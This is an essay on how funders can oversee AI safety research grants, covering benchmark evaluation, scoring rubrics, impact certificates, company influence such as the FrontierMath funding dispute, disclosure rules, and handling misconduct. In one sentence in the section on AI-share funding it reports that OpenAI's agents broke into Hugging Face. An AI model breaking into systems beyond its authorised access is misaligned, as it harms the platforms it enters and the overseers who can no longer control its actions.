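Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between those two scores with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (+0.02). A funder should therefore be wary of a correlation based on a handful of models, including one that a grantee offers as proof that its benchmark doesn't just measure capability.

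*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail, which treats a rude answer and a dangerous one alike. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines a widely used set of five benchmarks. The average pass rate on three parts of the set was already 92–94%, so a grantee who reports 94% on one of those parts has shown very little.

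For most grants, the simplest protection is to have the team measure one model's safety and general ability before and after applying its method. If safety rises by eight points and general ability doesn't change, the method probably did something specific to safety. If both rise by eight points, it may be ordinary capability work. If general ability falls by 20 points, the model may be safer only because it can do less. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to drop this kind of rule once a benchmark becomes popular, so the award should require it.

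### The dispute over scoring rubrics

It is easier to judge whether a grant was useful if the funder wrote down what it hoped the grant would achieve. In June 2025, the head of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress, argued that the major AI safety funders used no formal criteria for most of their AI governance grants. He had a stake in the matter, because all five funders he criticised had declined to support his organisation, which had run out of money and stopped work. He disclosed this in his post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He also published two of the rejection emails and sent the funders a draft of the post a week before publishing it.

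His model was public funding for homelessness services, where he had refereed applications for five years. A programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored the subjective criteria, and everyone could see the results. He thought such scoring mattered more in AI governance than elsewhere. A malaria funder can learn from infection rates which grants worked, but a funder trying to prevent a single catastrophe gets almost no such feedback, so its staff may keep backing whatever feels familiar.

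The claim of "no formal criteria" is a little too strong. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for governance grants, though it weighed them "holistically", and its email to him touched on about half. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, most recently 2.9, but applicants couldn't see what would earn a passing score.

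One fund manager replied that he didn't think any functional fund had formalised criteria, and that his fund deliberately included people with different principles. Another grantmaker worried that if advocates earned points for meetings with congressional staff, they could arrange hundreds of pointless ones. The critic answered that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and that its staff should be free to overrule the total score if they explain why.

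A Long-Term Future Fund manager had argued against rubrics years earlier. He compared his job to investing in start-ups, where no checklist identifies the best company, and expected a rubric to reward prestige. He preferred to predict whether each plan would work and learn from the results, but conceded that applicants would find his decisions harder to anticipate.

*David Kristoffersson's quick takes* proposes that funders let applicants request some of their scores. Kristoffersson accepts that this makes gaming easier, but argues that if the criteria are good proxies for value, applicants who chase them will also improve their projects. That condition is doubtful for research, where the available proxies are mostly the weak signs described above.

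Both sides argue mainly by analogy, but research grants differ from both homeless shelters and start-ups. A rubric seems most useful for deciding on renewals and for work whose products a funder can describe in advance, such as briefings for lawmakers. A rubric won't remove disagreement, since reviewers can give the same paper very different scores under the same instructions.

For exploratory research, written predictions may work better. Longview says it includes quantitative predictions when it recommends a grant. A programme officer might write "70% chance that another team uses this method within two years". If nobody does, the Brier score for that forecast is 0.7² = 0.49, where lower is better. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so an officer who averages above that over 30 grants would have done better by saying 50% every time. Each prediction takes a few minutes to write, and it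 gives a later evaluator a fixed target instead of leaving them to guess what the funder expected. Someone other than the officer should decide whether the prediction came true.

### Paying after the fact

A funder can avoid much of the forecasting by paying only for work that has already proved useful. It can offer a prize for a result it describes in advance, or give retroactive grants for work that nobody had to specify beforehand. Impact certificates are meant to help researchers who can't afford to wait for the money. Investors pay for a project at the start in exchange for a share of its certificate. If a funder later decides that the project did good, it buys the certificate, and the investors get the money.

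Scott Alexander organised a trial in 2023, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*. He promised at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects, and investors funded 18 projects. After six months, five judges estimated what each project was worth, and Alexander offered to buy the certificates at the median estimate. Some projects had collapsed and their investors lost everything, while others were worth far more than investors had predicted.

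In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, one judge thought any of his valuations could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, though he trusted his ranking more. Three projects accounted for almost all the value he found. Before the trial, one of the three had looked very promising to him, another too geeky, and the third like a scam. A grantmaker with the same first impressions would probably have funded only one of them, which is a good argument for judging late. He also recalled bidding to invest in one of the three. Judges should have to disclose such interests.

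The same judge admitted that a project's cost influenced his estimate of its value. That would be a serious flaw in a larger market. Suppose each project costs $10,000 and one in five succeeds. Investors who back five projects spend $50,000, so they break even only if the successful one sells for $50,000. If the judges value it at roughly its cost, the investors lose about 80% of their money and won't invest again.

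Manifund ran three more certificate programmes in early 2024. One was a larger round with more than 50 proposals, including some on AI alignment. *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs* names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund among the buyers who would award prizes a year later. Manifund was less enthusiastic about certificates after the three programmes. It had struggled to interest investors and hadn't found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

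Under this arrangement, investors bear the risk that a project fails, and the founder risks mainly time and reputation. The final funder pays nothing for failures, but it has to pay enough for successes to compensate investors for them. Investors also depend on what a buyer will want and be able to afford later. The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing, so an investor whose project took longer than planned may have one fewer buyer.

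Nobody in the chain automatically pays if a project causes harm. An investor in a project with a 10% chance of great benefit and a 10% chance of causing an accident can lose only the original stake, so the gamble may look attractive. For AI safety work that could cause serious harm, the final buyer would have to announce that it will judge a project by the risks it took as well as its results.

Work still needs to be verified when it is paid for afterwards. Manifund's *Verifying and Quantifying the Outcomes of Nonprofits*, a project proposal, warns that outcomes are hard to verify and value with certificates, and that paying for false or exaggerated claims could discredit the idea. The buyer still has to establish that the work exists, is correct and caused the benefit. However, the buyer has several years of evidence to use and only needs to check the few projects that someone thinks are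 worth buying.

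## Keeping the funder from bending the research

A funder that distorts research is unlikely to catch itself, so someone else has to notice, such as another funder, a journalist, or a reader deciding how far to trust a paper. These people rarely see the contract or the emails, so they have to rely on public information.

### How influence works

Choosing the topics is probably the most common way for a funder to bend research, and the hardest to object to. A company might fund ten studies of how criminals misuse its chatbot and none of how the chatbot's design misleads ordinary users. All ten papers could be honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this industrial distraction. Its examples include Coca-Cola, which funds research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The paper also describes industrial selection, in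 which a company picks researchers whose views and methods already suit it and then doesn't interfere with their work.

By choosing which teams to fund, a company can change what a whole field seems to show without changing any single result. Suppose 100 teams each publish one paper a year on whether a product is harmful. Half use a method that finds harm 60% of the time, and half use one that finds it 20% of the time, so 40% of the papers find harm. A company then funds 25 teams from the second group, and each of them starts publishing three papers a year. Of the 150 papers now published each year, 50 find harm, or 33%. Outsiders can't see which proposals the company turned down, but they can compare what it funds with what researchers without company money choose to study.

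A funder's control over publication is easier to spot if the award's terms are public. If they aren't, a lack of published failures is a useful sign. Facebook employees published a study showing that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed or did harm, though the company has presumably tried some.

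A company can also withdraw access to its models, so a researcher who depends on that access may go easy on the company without being asked. METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and says that its need for good relations with these companies affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Many careful editors would cut such a claim anyway, so this kind of influence is hard to identify. Outsiders can watch whether a critic loses access soon after a harsh report, but they can't see which criticisms a report left out.

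Hope of a renewal or a job puts similar pressure on researchers. A student whose credits are about to run out has a reason to avoid displeasing the funder. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Renewal dates and later jobs are often public, but they are weak evidence of influence because companies also hire people for being good at research. A funder can remove some of the pressure by deciding on renewal before it sees the results.

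The last route is undisclosed sponsorship. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points to a 2024 article on AI regulation in which five of the 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. An outsider can look for such ties in CVs, old acknowledgements and companies' lists of award winners.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched public records for industry ties behind 295 papers in leading journals. Readers could identify a link to a social media company in 20% of the papers, but the researchers found recent ties for 49%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties. The definition is broad, since it counts an author who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee and now studies Twitter. But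 the search also missed many ties. Public records showed only 14% of the years in which journal editors had company funding according to their CVs, so finding no ties in those records is weak evidence of independence.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, built it with more than 60 mathematicians and announced it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2% (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). The same day, Epoch AI published a new version of its paper with an acknowledgement thanking OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

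In January 2025, a critic pointed this out in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI had asked the mathematicians to sign confidentiality agreements and to avoid emailing about the problems. The critic thought most of them had therefore expected the questions and answers to stay with Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and every solution except those to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore had no such access.

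Many contributors did not know any of this. Replying to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said his organisation had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one. He said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source or OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later said the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's name and the details of its access, but then Epoch AI could have told all its contributors much more than it did.

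Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. That promise is hard to check, and it doesn't prevent a company from running each experimental version of a model on the benchmark and keeping whichever changes raise the score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's result was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on unseen problems.

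Fifty unseen problems make a fairly weak test. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions the company has, but would solve only 15% of equally hard new ones. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a comparison with 50 new problems would miss that ten-point gap more than half the time. When Epoch AI later ran its own tests, its results differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers innocent explanations, such as more computing time or a different selection of problems.

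Nothing public shows that OpenAI changed a question or that its score was dishonest. But mathematicians couldn't make an informed choice about whom they were working for, and readers had good reason to doubt a score that may have been sound. A sentence about OpenAI's role, included in both the first version of the paper and each contributor's agreement, would have prevented most of this harm. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch AI should have made openness with its contributors a condition of the deal.

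Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its larger donations and company contracts, including two more from OpenAI in 2026, one of them for an audit of FrontierMath's data.

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. There is no sign that OpenAI's money caused these errors. Keeping questions secret prevents companies from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes.

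### Does company money change results?

Nobody appears to have compared company-funded and independent AI safety studies of the same question. The nearest evidence comes from medical AI, where companies sell products that other people can test.

*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pools studies of software that looks for broken bones in scans.

| | Industry-funded (4 studies) | Not industry-funded (11 studies) |
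|---|---|---|
| Fractures correctly found | 94% (95% confidence interval 89–97%) | 89% (82–94%) |
| Scans without fractures correctly cleared | 86% (83–90%) | 90% (87–93%) |

The intervals overlap, and the funded studies reported better results on one measure and worse results on the other. Software that flags more scans as suspicious would produce the same pattern, so this is poor evidence that the funding biased the results in the products' favor.

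Other reviews give more reason for concern. In *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, 86.2% of the literature was independent, but for one emerging use of the software, the most favourable claims often came from manufacturers. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* describes a heart-scan technology that looked highly cost-effective in a model led by the technology's developer, but an independent assessment found too little evidence to build such a model. There is often little independent work to compare with. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 131 studies of products that analyse eye images, and only 38% were independent of the manufacturer.

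Older research on food found a much larger effect. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a 2007 analysis in which nutrition studies paid for entirely by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry money. A funder shouldn't apply that figure to AI safety, where a company may want researchers to find faults in its model so it can fix them.

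Results can also depend on choices that look technical, such as the threshold for statistical significance. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare how researchers at or working with Meta treated good and bad news about its platforms. In one internal study of benefits to well-being, researchers counted a result as significant if the probability of seeing it by chance was below 10%. A collaboration on the 2020 US election found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The raw probability was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after a correction for testing many outcomes. The researchers treated the result as not significant, though it would have met the first study's threshold. The stricter standard is defensible, but using it only for harms is a problem. A funder can prevent this by having the team set one threshold for good and bad results before it sees the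 data.

### Does it change the topics?

The evidence on topics is somewhat stronger. In the 2026 study of social media papers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five groups by the earlier work they cited. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Companies would have reason to prefer the first subject because it places more responsibility on users. But people who already studied false headlines may have been easier for companies to work with, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't show that money changed what anyone studied.

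*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while only the universities still studied ethics and bias. Just 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, medical use and misinformation, so company incentives can't explain most of this gap in coverage. The study also doesn't measure how company grants affect outside researchers.

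Company-funded research gets more attention. Gnewuch and Ruas examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Better equipment or stronger teams could explain this. But if companies favour certain questions when they fund research, later researchers will see more answers to those questions.

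A philanthropic funder's cheapest response is to spend some of its money on questions that companies have reason to avoid, such as whether a popular chatbot makes lonely users more dependent on it.

### Pooled funds

A company can limit its influence over research by giving money to a fund that someone else runs. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) for the Alignment Project. The company said its money did not influence the selection process and would pay for more of the projects that had already passed review.

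That claim could be checked just by publishing the dates when UK AISI ranked the proposals and when OpenAI made its offer. If the ranking came first, the gift could change how many projects got money but not their order.

Influence over later rounds is harder to rule out. OpenAI's gift was about a fifth of the first round's £27 million, and a fund that could lose a fifth of its budget has a reason to choose topics its donor likes. UK AISI also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as backers, along with governments and philanthropies. This mix helps because no single donor can close the fund by leaving. A donor could reduce the pressure further by committing money for several rounds and paying it in advance.

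The AI Safety Fund shows how such a separation can disappear. When the Meridian Institute stopped running it, the Frontier Model Forum took over, and the Forum's founding members are four AI companies that helped set up the fund. Nothing public suggests that these companies have steered a grant. But the latest 11 grants came from calls that went out before the change, so the next set of topics will be a better test of whether they do. A pooled fund's founding agreement should name an independent successor in case the manager closes.

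### Publication rights and disclosure

A right to publish protects a finished report but doesn't guarantee that there will be one. In METR's 2026 exercise, the companies could withhold their own confidential information but had no right to approve the public report, which improved on some earlier arrangements. However, a company could leave unannounced at any time before it had approved any of that information for release, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. If METR announced the participants at the start next time, readers would know if one left.

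Evaluators can also describe what they removed. After METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material it had redacted, such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. Readers still have to trust him that the conclusions were unaffected, but they can ask about the kinds of material he listed.

Disclosure should cover free services as well as money. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists ChatGPT and Codex access from OpenAI, which the training programme valued at $120,000. Some details may stay private, though. METR's confidentiality levels, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), apply to funding and relationships with AI companies, among other things.

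Software can make disclosures easier to search. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* describes a program that collected disclosed industry ties from 2,046 studies of possible causes of cancer. A funder could run a similar program on its grantees' papers in an afternoon, but the program would miss undisclosed ties.

An award could therefore require the first public version of any output to state who paid, who could see the data, who could delay or change the text, and what free access the team received. Anyone who contributes should get the same information before starting work.

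### Protection for people who test models

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test its products in good faith and follow agreed rules. Strauss and colleagues think such protection is probably necessary before companies will give outside researchers access to deployed systems, because the data could expose the companies to lawsuits too. The promise should also cover account suspensions, which are a more common risk for researchers than lawsuits when safety tests look like abuse.

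The rules need to be specific. They might allow a researcher to try to get dangerous advice out of a model, but not to read other customers' conversations. They should also say how long the company has to fix a problem before the researcher may publish, because without a deadline the company could block publication indefinitely. Even a good safe harbour doesn't oblige the company to renew anyone's credits, so it works best alongside money from someone else.

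### Fees or free credits

Organisations that evaluate AI companies' models have settled on quite different rules about taking those companies' money.

| | Payment from AI companies | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but accepts substantial free tokens | No donations from employees of leading AI companies |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees that never depend on the result | No other grants or investments from companies it evaluates |
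| Epoch AI | Fees at least as high as industry consultants charge | Seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes |

Under METR's policy, no company pays its salaries, so METR can refuse a bad agreement without laying anyone off. But the tokens are valuable, as the theft of about $600,000 worth showed, and METR's own account of its risk report shows that it also depends on access.

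Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out an approach that makes payment explicit and keeps it from depending on a favourable result. The evaluator still wants repeat business, however. The published rules also don't mention pooled funds, although Apollo Research is one of the 11 recipients of grants from the AI Safety Fund, which got some of its money from AI companies. Allowing such grants would be reasonable, but the policy should address them.

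METR's rule seems better for public judgements about whether a company is safe, and fees are easier to defend for technical work that the company wants done. In either case, a foundation could buy the tokens at the normal price. This would cost more, and the company could still close the account, but it could no longer threaten to take back a gift.

### Funders that fail to deliver

A funder can also damage research by promising support and not providing it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its own Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. OpenAI had disbanded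 the team earlier that month. An outside grantee would have had even less power than this internal team to insist on the promised support.

The promise was also hard to check. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of compute. The team would get 20 units over four years, or about four in the first ten months if OpenAI spread them evenly. The promise didn't include a schedule, though. If the company's total later grew to 1,000 units, the team's 20 units would be 2% of it. A checkable promise would state the number of processor-hours per quarter and who can see the usage records. A grantee should also avoid hiring people for experiments that depend on compute it doesn't have yet.

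Grantees may also have to return money they have already received. After FTX collapsed, the managers of its bankruptcy tried to recover money for its customers and other creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity group that then included EA Funds, announced in late 2023 that it would pay back about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. American bankruptcy law allows the recovery of some transfers made up to two years before a bankruptcy, even when the recipient did nothing wrong.

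A demand like that could shut down a small team that has spent its grant on salaries. The team can't audit a billionaire's finances, but it can record what each grant paid for and avoid relying on one donor for its whole budget. It should also get legal advice before returning any money, because a voluntary repayment to the wrong party might not settle the claim.

### When the money comes from AI shares

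Much of the new money for AI safety may soon come from people who own stakes in AI companies. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public would lead to roughly $40 billion a year in new giving across all causes (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The projection uses another person's estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets and assumes that donors give away 10% a year. Berger had basically no idea how much of the money would pass through Coefficient Giving.

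*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Suppose a foundation holds 80% of its assets in AI shares and gives away a fixed proportion of its assets each year. If the shares lose half their value, its budget falls by 40%. A report that badly damaged a company's reputation could therefore reduce the money available for the next report. Donors who have pledged all their shares to charity still have this conflict, because a higher share price means more money for the causes they care about.

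Berger replies that the alternative may be no scrutiny at all. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Redwood Research was one of the two main groups OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million the previous November. Berger says organisations of this kind clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and that government safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. He has an interest in saying so, but companies and governments had years to build something similar. He also rejects the idea that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation", and most of the money it has given so far came from a Facebook fortune.

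The link between research funding and AI share prices may even help at times. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, partly because gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most. During a boom, companies build more powerful models and donors have more money to fund research on them. But if a serious accident made shares fall, investigators would lose funding just when people needed them.

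Donors could sell some of their shares early and pay several years of a grant in advance. Grantees could look for money elsewhere, as METR has done with the Pew and Packard foundations and the UK government. They could also keep a reserve. A nonprofit that spends $5 million a year and has $5 million in the bank can finish an unwelcome report and still have most of a year to find a new donor.

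## Responding when a check fails

The reason a check failed is usually unclear. When 300 promised test dialogues never arrive, or nobody can account for $7,500 of compute credits, the funder has to find out why before the evidence disappears, and without treating an honest team as suspects.

### The order of response

American universities that take federal health-research money must follow a fixed procedure when someone alleges research misconduct. The rules are in *Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A private funder can borrow much of the procedure and shorten the deadlines.

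1. Ask for an explanation. A short, neutral email that names the missing item and asks for a reply within two weeks will probably settle most cases.
2. Preserve the records. The funder can save its own emails, export the compute provider's usage data and copy the public repository. If it suspects fabrication, this step comes first. Universities must, whenever possible, secure the records before they tell the researcher about the allegation, or at the same time.
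3. Pause payment or access. This might mean holding back the next tranche or freezing one API key. Freezing everything can hurt people nobody suspects, as it did in the bitcoin-mining case.
4. Bring in the host institution. A university controls its own servers and can require its staff to cooperate.
5. Investigate. Someone with no ties to the team or the programme officer should compare the records and interview the people involved.
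6. Decide in writing. The researcher should see the draft and the evidence first. Under the federal rules, they have 30 days to comment.
7. Allow an appeal to someone who took no part in the decision.
8. Recover what can be recovered, and correct any published work. If the investigation clears the researcher, the funder should tell everyone who heard about the allegation.

Universities get 90 days for a first inquiry, which can't end in a finding of misconduct. They then have 30 days to begin a full investigation and 180 days to finish it, so a case can take 300 days without an extension. That is too long for a case about a $1,000 credit, where the first three steps are probably enough.

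Giving a researcher the chance to reply can change the result. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes a case in which a university found 16 instances of misconduct by one researcher. The researcher's response persuaded the inspector general to drop one plagiarism allegation, but the findings about data stood.

Many AI safety researchers work alone or in a team of three, with no host institution for a funder to call. In health research, small institutions can report allegations to the federal Office of Research Integrity, which helps them work out how to proceed. I know of no equivalent for AI safety, but several funders could share the cost of an investigator available to all of them.

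People who report problems also need protection, since they are often junior. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2024 to March 2025 describes a nonprofit that dismissed a manager who had raised a safety concern. The NSF ordered the nonprofit to reinstate the manager with back pay. A private funder can't order reinstatement, but it can prohibit retaliation in the award terms.

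### Failure, poor management or deceit

Honest failure, poor management and deceit can all end with no paper, but they tend to leave different evidence.

| | Records | Spending | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | Dated notes, failed runs, a half-working prototype | Fits the work | Specific, and sometimes embarrassing |
| Poor management | Gaps, lost files | Late or muddled accounts | Vague, but consistent with what turns up |
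| Deceit | Altered, or deleted after the first question | Hidden, or for something else | Change when new evidence appears |

These are only tendencies. An honest researcher can panic and give a bad answer, and a careful fraud may keep excellent notes.

The federal research misconduct standard is a useful guide to how much proof a funder needs. Under eCFR's *Subpart A—General*, misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution must show that misconduct is more likely than not, and must consider credible evidence of honest error. Missing records count against researchers who deliberately destroyed them after learning of the allegation, or who say they have them but refuse to hand them over. A grantee who kept the only copy of their files on a hard drive that failed was careless, but the missing files alone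 don't show deceit.

Poor management can turn into deceit when someone tries to cover it up. The NSF ended a graduate student's award because he missed a deadline. He then sent an image that appeared to show he had replied in time. He told investigators the image was genuine but later admitted in writing that he had altered it. The NSF excluded him from federal awards for a year, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025).

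Investigators can also disagree. When two universities examined allegations about the same researcher's work, one found negligent data management but no falsification, while the other found misconduct, dismissed him and returned more than $700,000 to the NSF. The universities may have examined different experiments, since he had worked at both. The inspector general reviewed the two sets of evidence together and concluded that he had falsified data. If two funders have doubts about one grantee, it therefore makes sense for the same investigator to see both files.

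A departure from the budget is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing. For US private foundations, such spending is not diversion if it still serves the grant's purpose, according to the IRS's *Violations of expenditure responsibility requirements*. A team that moved $20,000 from travel to computing for the same project may have broken a rule requiring prior approval, but it hasn't stolen the money.

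### What public agencies can do

eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance* lists the powers of US federal agencies. An agency can start by attaching special conditions to an award. If those can't fix the problem, it can withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, or suspend or end the award. It can also begin proceedings to debar the recipient, which means excluding them from new federal awards across the government, and pursue other legal remedies.

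The NSF's recent results give some idea of how often this happens.

| | April–September 2025 | October 2025–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money recovered through investigations | $2,917,528 | $1,293,147 |
| Civil settlements, judgments and compliance plans | 4 | 2 |
| Findings of research misconduct | 7 | 1 |
| Suspensions, debarments and voluntary exclusions | 5 | 4 |
| Criminal convictions or guilty pleas | 0 | 0 |

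Investigators recovered about $4.2 million over the year, less than 0.05% of the agency's $9.06 billion annual budget. The amount misused could be much larger.

Many of the cases did not involve faked science. One company agreed to pay up to $500,000 because its lead researcher was working full-time for somebody else. A university drew on three awards over 90 times while a lead researcher was on unpaid leave, and later returned more than $402,000. An AI safety funder could catch similar problems by asking every few months whether the people named in the award still work on the project.

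Even agencies with legal powers can be slow. A company founder who had diverted grant money, some of it to himself, first appeared in the inspector general's reports in 2018. He eventually pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to three years' probation and $200,000 in restitution. The NSF did not debar him until the six months ending in March 2026.

Penalties also depend on who decides. The NSF's inspector general recommended a three-year debarment for a researcher who had faked data in six publications, but the NSF imposed five years. The inspector general recommended one year for a graduate student who had fabricated data, but the NSF chose milder restrictions without debarment. The inspector general has since stopped recommending specific sanctions, citing a lack of staff, according to Cohen Seglias' *After Misconduct, Debar, Retrain?*. This will make it harder for outsiders to compare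 the inspector general's views with the NSF's decisions.

In December 2025, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed to pay $15 million, the largest recent settlement in these sources. According to the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, the institute admitted that six federal grants had paid for research behind 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images, and that a supervising researcher had not overseen the work closely enough. It also admitted that another researcher had won four grants with applications that discussed an article without disclosing similar problems in it. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court determined liability.

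The institute had to pay partly for bad supervision. The lawyer Eugenie Reich said those 14 papers showed a pattern of flawed data that the supervisor should have noticed, which she distinguished from fraud. She represented Sholto David, the outsider who had spotted many of the suspect images and filed the lawsuit. American law allows private citizens to sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money, and David received $2.625 million of the settlement.

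Most of the evidence in the Dana-Farber case had been public for years, Reich told Retraction Watch (*Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million*, 2025). The case still took 20 months, which lawyers considered fast because such lawsuits usually take at least three years. Dana-Farber got credit for cooperating, including by volunteering further allegations against its own researchers. Private funders could easily copy this by promising not to penalize a team in the next funding round for a mistake it reports itself.

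### What private funders can do

Private funders rely mostly on the contract, the grantee's hope of another grant, and reputation. They can't debar anyone or force a stranger to hand over documents.

| | Public agency | Private funder |
|---|---|---|
| Getting records | Audits and legal powers | Whatever the award allows |
| Stopping money | Suspend or end the award | Hold the next tranche or end the award |
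| Recovering money | Disallow costs, settle or sue | Ask, negotiate or sue for breach |
| Future awards | Can exclude someone across government | Can refuse only its own money |
| Telling others | Official findings | Private warnings or a public statement |

US tax law strengthens some of these contracts by requiring private foundations to oversee certain grants more closely, mostly those to organisations that aren't public charities. The recipient of such a grant must sign a promise to repay any money it doesn't use for the agreed purpose, according to the IRS's *Terms of grants*. It must also report every year and let the foundation see its books.

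If a recipient diverts money for the first time, the foundation must take reasonable steps to get it back or have it restored to the project. It must also stop further payments until the recipient promises not to do it again and takes extra precautions. A foundation that ignores these duties may owe tax on the money. Similarly, if reports are missing, the IRS requires the foundation to make a reasonable effort to get them and to withhold future payments.

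None of this obliges a foundation to sue. Exponent Philanthropy's *Can a foundation recoup grant funds from a grantee?* quotes advice to consider the size of the grant, how serious the diversion was, and whether the recipient could repay. Suppose a small nonprofit has misused $60,000. A lawsuit would cost $25,000 and has a 50% chance of success, but the nonprofit could probably repay only half. The expected recovery is

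0.5 × 0.5 × $60,000 = $15,000

so the funder would lose $10,000 on average. It might still sue to deter others, but a repayment plan or an offer to finish the work would usually be better. Work paid for in arrears largely avoids the problem, because the funder can simply refuse the next claim.

For most private funders, the main sanction is to decline the next application. This takes little effort and needs no proof, so it is also easy to use unfairly. A researcher who gets a one-line rejection can't correct a false claim about, for example, a missing dataset. If the reason is the researcher's conduct, the funder should tell them what it believes happened and let them respond.

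### When the next funder doesn't know

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch Zhang, 2023) describes applications that funders rejected, drawing mostly on experience at the Long-Term Future Fund. Some examples have altered details or combine several cases to preserve anonymity.

- A past grantee had produced no results, not even negative ones, and had given no explanation.
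- An academic presented a project as a new line of research. A respected scientist in a neighbouring field said that it was routine there.
- An application was full of safety vocabulary and had endorsements, but the fund's managers couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary capability research.
- Rumours about an applicant led to an investigation, which found problems serious enough to reject the application. Linch's examples of such problems include credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts.
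- Another past grantee had delivered, but the results were mediocre. This may have been the most common reason on the list.

Linch chose the examples partly because they illustrate risks, so they aren't evidence of how common these problems are. Many of the projects later got money from other funders or private donors.

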